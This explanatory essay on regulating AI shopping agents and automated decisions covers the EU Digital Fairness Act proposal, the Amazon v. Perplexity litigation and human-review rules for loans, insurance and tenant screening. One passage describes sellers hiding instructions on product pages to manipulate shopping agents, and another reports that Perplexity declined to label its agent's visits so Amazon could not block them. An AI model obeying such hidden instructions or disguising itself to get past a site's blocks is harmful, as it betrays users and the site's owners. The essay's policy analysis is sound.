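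The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to the national laws of 27 countries. If an agent orders twelve boxes instead of two, those laws will determine whether the user, the provider or the shop bears the loss. William Fry notes that the Commission's introductory text preserves consumer rights even when an agent acts alone, so the user could still return the boxes if the ordinary rules allowed it, though this would be little help if the agent bought a concert ticket for the wrong date.

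Sellers may try to manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a product page where only software will read them. Article 10 of the proposal bans web pages that deceive or manipulate consumers. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a page that deceives a consumer's software.

Article 27 deals with sales in which both sides use software. The seller could give the required information in a machine-readable format and leave out the usual order button, and the consumer would get a readable confirmation afterwards. Leaving out the button makes sense because it is designed to catch a person's attention, which is unnecessary when a program places the order. But the consumer might then first see the terms after the contract was made.

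These rules are not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for the most widespread violations.

British regulators have so far relied on existing consumer law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a joint statement in which four of them ask firms to consider how users give an agent permission, how users learn about commercial interests behind its suggestions, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Article 26 addresses much the same problems, but the statement does not prescribe any settings.

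### Can a shop refuse the agent?

A user's consent to an agent has little effect if shops block the agent. Under the Commission's proposal, a shop could not force customers to use an agent, but it would not have to accept one either. An American lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns the narrower question of whether an agent that shops against the retailer's wishes breaks anti-hacking law.

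Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. The experiment makes that motive plausible, since its agent was less likely to pick sponsored products.

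Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. She ordered the company to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. The appeals court put her order on hold while it considered the case.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, relying on how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the assistant therefore "cannot operate wholly independently" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon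 was unlikely to win under either law (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

This ruling concerned a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. The judges did not rule that Amazon must admit shopping agents or that it may not block them by technical means, and they did not decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers and logs in to Amazon from there. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, FindLaw reports.

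The reasoning fits the idea that a person may choose a tool to shop with. It is less reassuring about steering, because the tool may not serve the user even if she is treated as the one who acts. Judge Chesney's concern about private data also partly remains. Screenshots of a shopping account can show addresses and past orders, and a user who consents to the help may not realise that she is sending those screenshots to another company.

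### Does confirming each purchase protect the buyer?

Most people seem to want the final say on a purchase. A report by the same British regulators cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People were also much more worried about a payment they could not undo than about a bad café recommendation. Most respondents in the survey by Bambauer and Risch did prefer an algorithm to decide on a bank loan, but the alternative was a decision by a stranger at the bank, whereas shoppers can choose for themselves.

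In five studies by Demirdag with 2,535 participants, covering decisions such as dating matches and loan applications, people were less satisfied with an algorithm's decision than with a human's because they felt they understood it less. Letting them see the information behind the decision raised both trust and satisfaction. In four further studies with 3,121 participants, people considered algorithms less biased than humans but still trusted human decisions more. This pattern did not hold for purchases of material goods, which is mildly encouraging for software that buys household products. The studies date from 2022 and measured how people felt about decisions, so they cannot show whether people would notice a bad one.

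No study seems to have tested directly whether shoppers keep reading an agent's requests for confirmation or start approving them by reflex. Research on automation bias gives reason to expect reflexive approval, and so does the small saving from careful checking. Suppose a household's agent proposes five orders a week, or 260 a year, and gets 2% of them wrong. If each of the roughly five bad orders costs €10 after returns, perfect checking would save about €50 a year. Spending two minutes on every order would take almost nine hours, so a user who stops reading carefully is behaving sensibly.

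If only 25 of those orders exceeded the price cap, checking them would take 50 minutes and would cover the most expensive mistakes. This is a good argument for the middle setting, but it assumes that the user picks a sensible cap. Someone in a hurry on first use may set it high just to avoid being asked about orders.

The request's content matters as much as its frequency. A price and a seller's name let the user catch an order for twelve boxes, but they don't reveal that the agent passed over the same goods at €29. The compulsory disclosure of payments helps with this, but if nearly every shop pays the provider, the user would see the same warning on almost every order and would probably learn to ignore it. Showing the cheapest comparable offer next to the proposed one would let her check the agent's choice.

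Confirmation can also shift the blame to the user. If the man taps "yes" on twelve boxes, the provider can argue that he approved them, even if it was the fifth request he had received that morning. Providers could test how carefully users check these requests by planting mistaken orders, as firms can with human reviewers, and cancelling any that users approve.

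## Which decisions could run without human review, and under what safeguards?

A household can choose how often its shopping agent asks for confirmation, but a loan applicant usually has no say in how the lender decides, so that has to be chosen by the lender or set by law. The main options differ most in how many cases a person reviews.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Its software would approve 600 and refuse 400, and 100 of those decisions would be uncertain. Fifty applicants would opt out of automation if they could, and 80 refused applicants would ask for a review. Each review costs $40.

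| Rule | Cases a person looks at | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case with the software's help | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Software may approve, but only a person may refuse | 400 | $16,000 |
| Review on request after a refusal | 80 | $3,200 |
| Opt-out beforehand | 50 | At least $2,000 |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | 100 | $4,000 |
| Institutional oversight only | 0 | The cost of audits |
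| No automation | 1,000 | More than $40,000, because people do all the work |

### What the simpler rules offer

The arguments for having a person decide every application go beyond accuracy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that people can correct errors and bias, answer morally and legally for a decision, and respond with empathy. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing pupil is caring for siblings and allows more time. A loan officer might similarly distinguish a payment missed during a family illness from a habit of not paying. But learning why someone missed a payment takes a conversation, and a firm that pays for 1,000 reviews has a financial incentive to keep them short. Too often, an employee approves whatever the software recommends and then takes the blame for its mistakes.

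One safeguard is to let software approve applications but require a person to make any refusal, so that reviewers spend their time on the decisions that hurt applicants. American health insurance is moving towards this rule. The Colorado General Assembly adopted it for denials based on medical necessity. From January 2027, Georgia will require a licensed healthcare provider to approve any refusal that an insurer's AI proposes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Insurers have voluntarily accepted much of the rule, promising in AHIP's *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization* to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027 and to keep having medical professionals review refusals on clinical grounds. This review doesn't protect patients if the professionals barely look at each case. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that recent lawsuits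 accuse insurers of denying claims within seconds.

The rule also changes whom a lender approves. A lender that earns $800 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default breaks even at a default risk of 13.8%. If reviewing each refusal costs $40 in staff time, the lender does better to approve applicants up to a risk of 14.5%. It could also avoid the review by offering a doubtful applicant a loan at an interest rate nobody would accept, so the rule has to cover very bad terms as well as refusals.

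Review on request is much cheaper than reviewing every decision, and each request may bring in a fact that the software lacked. But few people ask for review, as KFF's figures on Medicare Advantage appeals show.

An opt-out suits people who object to a machine judging them, however accurate it is. The firm has to keep a manual process running for a small number of applicants, who will probably wait longer. The rule doesn't help most victims of a mistake, because they have to choose before they know anything is wrong.

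A ban on automation makes most sense where a prediction is too weak, or its use too objectionable, for any safeguard to fix. In other cases, a ban means losing benefits such as the lower default rate in the car-loan experiment and the consistency of a fixed model.

### When is a review worth its cost?

In a deferral system, the software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Its main attraction is that reviewers can concentrate on cases where they are likely to do better than the machine. The system should refer a case when:

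(m − h) × L > k

Here m is the chance that the machine gets this case wrong, h is the chance that the person does, L is the loss from a wrong decision and k is the cost of the review. The left-hand side is the loss the firm can expect a review to prevent. Courts applying the *Mathews* test weigh similar things without using a formula.

Suppose a review costs $40. A wrongful refusal costs the lender $300 in lost profit and the applicant $1,700, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. The total loss is $2,000, so a review is worthwhile if the reviewer's chance of error is more than 2 percentage points below the machine's (40 ÷ 2,000). A lender that counts only its own $300 loss will pay for a review only if the difference is more than 13.3 points (40 ÷ 300).

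Firms may review too few decisions even if they measure everything correctly and wish nobody harm. Suppose a machine has a 12% chance of getting an application wrong and a person has a 7% chance. Human review would cost $40 and prevent $100 of expected loss, but only $15 of that loss would fall on the lender, so the lender has no financial reason to pay for it. The law could require the review, or make firms compensate people they wrongly refuse. Compensation would work best for mistakes of fact, such as attributing a stranger's debt to the applicant, because nobody can prove that a particular applicant would have repaid.

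Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests a version of the formula that accounts for this, using predictions of when a river would be too warm for salmon. In its main example, missing a warm day counts as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm counts as three times as bad. An infallible reviewer should then check a "safe" prediction if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33%. A lender could likewise set different thresholds for reviewing refusals and approvals.

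A model's uncertainty does not by itself justify human review. If an applicant has an even chance of defaulting and the reviewer sees only the same file as the model, the reviewer will probably do no better. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the referred cases. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still help if the model does badly on those cases.

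Reviewers' time is limited too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that refer some cases to a small number of experts, where the cost of a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a backlog raises the referral cost k from $40 to $100, the person's advantage over the model must exceed 5 points, instead of 2, to justify a referral. The system gets human feedback only on the cases it refers, so if it never refers a certain kind of application, it may never learn that people would handle those applications better.

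*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested deferral in an online experiment in which ordinary people judged whether statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 73.3% of the time on its own. People were right 68.9% of the time without its help and 72.3% when they saw its estimate for every statement. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. Accuracy was almost the same when the estimate was hidden from them. People improved accuracy on the uncertain statements, but on the others they gave their own judgment too much weight.

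Better models leave less for reviewers to do. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model given internet access, would cut the share of statements worth passing to people from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The gain per referred statement would therefore be about 5 points with GPT-4o and 3 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If lending followed the same pattern, a review alongside the new model would still prevent almost $60 of loss at L = $2,000, but it would save the lender less than $10.

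That pattern may not hold for lending. The participants were not professionals, and a loan applicant, unlike a statement, can explain what is missing from the file. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Who gets referred

A deferral system can treat groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain from uncertain cases can widen the gap in accuracy between groups, even while average accuracy improves. In lending, people with short or patchy credit histories tend to get less certain predictions, and past discrimination has made such histories more common in some groups. If a lender refers 5% of one group and 20% of another for a four-day review, people in the second group are four times as likely to wait those four days for a decision.

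Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine how British law would treat this. They compare two designs in which a model advises a loan officer. In selective abstention, the software withholds its prediction when it is uncertain, and the officer decides without it. In selective friction, the officer always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones as a prompt to think harder. Both designs measure uncertainty by entropy:

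H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted chance of default. H is 0 when the prediction is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%.

A lender that approves anyone with a default risk below 14% would send its reviewers many of the wrong files if it referred cases by entropy (H) alone. Its closest calls are at around 14%, where H is only about 0.58. Entropy is highest at a 50% risk, but refusing an applicant with that risk is an easy decision for this lender.

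Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention creates two tracks, with some applicants getting a quick decision with the model's help while others wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Abstention also discards information, since even an uncertain prediction may improve the officer's decision. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would therefore have to explain why it could not recalibrate its model, use different thresholds for different groups or show a flag instead of abstaining.

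Flagging uncertain predictions keeps all applicants in the same process, and Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer. But officers can misuse flags. An officer may follow an uncertain, unfavourable prediction without thinking, or may overrule it because of information the model lacked. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about officers refusing a loan despite a favourable prediction, because a flag could give a prejudiced officer an excuse to turn down someone the model would have approved. Their paper is a legal analysis, so it cannot show how often this happens or which design leads to better decisions.

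A referral can also help an applicant by giving a second chance to someone the software would otherwise have refused. For someone it would have approved, a referral only adds a delay. A lender could avoid much of the harm by referring uncertain refusals and letting uncertain approvals stand, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

Researchers have also tried to correct the imbalance directly. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) developed a way to adjust an existing model so that it can abstain without putting a group at a disadvantage. In their tests, moderate rates of abstention avoided the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. To use such a method, a lender would need some information about which groups applicants belong to, which American lenders often cannot ask for. The method also would not make the reviewers fairer.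 *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports that abstention can work well when a model is already equally accurate for every group, so better data on people with thin credit files may help more.

### Oversight of the whole system

Green proposes institutional oversight as the main way to control algorithms in government. An agency would first have to justify its system in writing. Green would ban some uses, such as police use of facial recognition, however accurate the software. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task, and outsiders can examine its code, its training data and how its developers built it. The agency would need stronger evidence for decisions with higher stakes.

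| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

If the agency plans to have people oversee the software, it must also show that they can. Green suggests experiments first with ordinary people, then with the staff who would do the job. Monitoring would continue after launch, for instance to see whether staff override the system more often for one race than another. Without such evidence, policymakers should assume that the review does not work.

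The public or an elected body must then approve the agency's plan. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Departments must first publish a report on how they intend to use the technology, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting.

Green wrote only about government, but private firms could also produce the written justification. A lender could explain why it predicts default, how accurate its model is for each group and what evidence it has that its reviewers catch mistakes. A system that only predicts repayment would fit the top left of the table if it passed the tests. Green would not give software the same freedom in decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations.

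Public approval is harder to apply to a bank, which doesn't answer to voters. A regulator could approve each system on the public's behalf, or it could consult the public on standards for a type of system, such as tenant screening, and check firms against them. Standards seem more practical because a regulator couldn't hold a public meeting about every lender's model. Firms would also resist publishing their code, but an independent auditor could inspect it in confidence.

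Prior approval can slow useful changes too. When the pandemic made old credit scores misleading, lenders needed to change their models quickly. Waiting months for permission would have kept outdated models in use longer. A regulator could let firms make urgent changes immediately and justify them afterwards.

British public bodies already have an equality duty that resembles part of Green's proposal. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was. Sargeant and colleagues point out that private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance. Parliament could give them one without requiring a public vote on every model.

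Institutional oversight can fail as easily as human review if it becomes paperwork. A firm may write a careful justification that nobody compares with its actual decisions.

### What an audit has to measure

Percentages alone can mislead an auditor. In 2026, insurers in several American health programmes began to publish the share of prior authorisation requests they refuse. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, refusal rates for standard requests ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth, according to KFF. But an insurer that receives 2,000 requests per 1,000 members and refuses 5% would turn down about 100, as would one that receives 600 and refuses 17%. Insurers do not have to publish the number of requests or break down the results by treatment type. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate for appeals may have received no appeals.

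Wrongful refusals are the hardest mistakes to count. An auditor can find factual mistakes by taking a random sample of refused applications and checking the records with the applicants, much as the inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. To find mistaken predictions, a lender needs evidence about whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse, and limit the harm by writing off their debts if they cannot pay. It could also trace refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, though they were probably better risks than those every lender refused.

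Suppose a large lender refuses 100,000 applications, and about 5% of those refusals rest on a factual mistake. A random sample of 460 files would usually estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points. At $40 a file, reviewing the sample would cost about $18,000, compared with $4 million for all the refusals. But the sample would include only about 23 of the 5,000 people the lender had wrongly refused. Even if the audit led the lender to fix the cause, it would not help most of those people unless the lender then looked for them. A firm with good audits therefore still needs a way for individuals to correct their records.

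The audit should also cover reviewers. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging how uncertain the model was, whether it triggered a flag, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with it. An auditor could combine these logs with planted test cases to see whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Comparing referral rates and waiting times across groups would show whether some face longer delays.

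### Four decisions

The best rule depends on the circumstances of the decision.

| | Blocked card payment | Refused $500 loan | Rejected tenancy application | Denied medical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Usually a nuisance | A dearer loan or none | Loss of a home | A large bill or worse health |
| Can the firm undo it? | Usually within minutes | Usually within days | Only until someone else takes the flat | Not if the delay has harmed the patient |
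| Time to decide | Seconds | Hours or days | Days | Usually days, sometimes hours |
| Does the firm learn of its mistake? | Often at once | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly if someone appeals |
| Who has the missing facts? | The cardholder | The applicant | The applicant or a former landlord | The patient's doctor |

Nobody at the bank can review a card payment while the customer stands at the till, and a review would not be worth $40 anyway. If a wrong block does $20 of harm, replacing a machine that is wrong half the time with a person who is never wrong would save only $10 a case. But the bank can message the customer to ask whether she made the payment, which costs almost nothing. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a bank that can pay for more information about a suspicious transaction, such as a report on the device. The information is worth buying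 only if the expected gain in accuracy is enough to cover the fee, and the customer's answer easily meets that condition.

A bank could block suspicious payments automatically and have staff monitor the totals. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also places financial fraud detection under this kind of oversight. But if the bank freezes the whole account, the customer may be unable to pay her rent, and a text message is a weak check if a thief has her phone. She should then be able to reach someone who can restore her access within hours.

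A lender could refuse $500 loans automatically as long as it shows applicants the facts it used and has someone answer disputes about them. A wrongful refusal might cost the lender $40 in profit and the applicant $200, so a $40 review would be worthwhile only if a person's chance of error was more than 16.7 percentage points lower than the machine's. A lender that counted only its own loss would never review a case. Review makes more sense when an applicant disputes a fact. If 40% of such disputes are justified and the reviewer decides 95% of all disputes correctly, review reduces the chance of error from 40% to 5% and prevents an average of $84 of loss per dispute. For a $10,000 loan, the lender could also refer refusals close to the cut-off to an employee who can phone the applicant.

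Review after the decision does little for a rejected applicant if the landlord has already let the flat to someone else. Referring uncertain cases to a human reviewer may not help either. If a screening company adds a stranger's eviction to an applicant's report, the mistake is in the data, so the software may give her rejection a high confidence score and not refer her case.

A better safeguard is to show the applicant the report before the landlord decides and give her a day to respond. If the flat rents for $1,800 a month, an extra empty day costs the landlord about $60. If the delay saves one applicant in 20 from a wrongful rejection that would cost her $1,500, it prevents $75 of harm on average, only slightly more than it costs. The case would be stronger if she could check the report before applying, since the flat would not have to stay empty while she did.

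The right safeguard for a medical claim depends partly on whether the patient has already had the treatment. If she has, the insurer can correct a wrongful denial by paying, so human review on request may be enough for a modest bill. If she is still waiting, delay could harm her, so it is easier to justify requiring a clinician to approve any refusal. Insurers usually have time for this. KFF found that the median response to a standard request took about a day in 2025, when federal rules allowed 14 or 15 days.

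Software could approve treatment immediately, or ask for a missing document instead of refusing. A clinician reviewing a possible refusal would need time to read the patient's records and a way to contact the treating doctor. An outside body should also check a random sample of refusals, because most patients never appeal.

### Where the disagreement remains

Most people on either side could probably accept automatic blocks on card payments, as long as customers can lift them quickly. They would disagree more about the small loan. If audits showed that disputes almost never changed the result, someone who values procedure only for its accuracy would drop human review, but someone who believes every applicant deserves a hearing would keep it. The second person might also object to protecting a $10,000 borrower more than a $500 borrower, who may be poorer. The deferral formula cannot resolve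 this disagreement, because people also disagree about whether L should include only money or also the humiliation of a refusal that nobody will discuss.

An opponent of tenant screening might argue that landlords should not reject people over old evictions at all, so correcting the report only makes an unfair practice more efficient. A landlord could reply that without screening, they would rely more on references and first impressions, which can be unfair to other applicants.

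People disagree about the medical case even if they agree on the error rates. If 5% of the software's refusals were wrong, compared with 8% of those that doctors make on their own, someone who cares mainly about accuracy might let the software refuse by itself. Others would still want a doctor to be responsible for each refusal.

The rule that only a person may refuse narrows this dispute. A doctor who sees only the software's proposed refusals can overturn some but cannot add new ones, so the review cannot increase the number of patients wrongly refused. It may delay care, and doctors will sometimes approve care that the software was right to refuse. The two sides would then have to decide how much more all members should pay in premiums to have a doctor consider every refusal.
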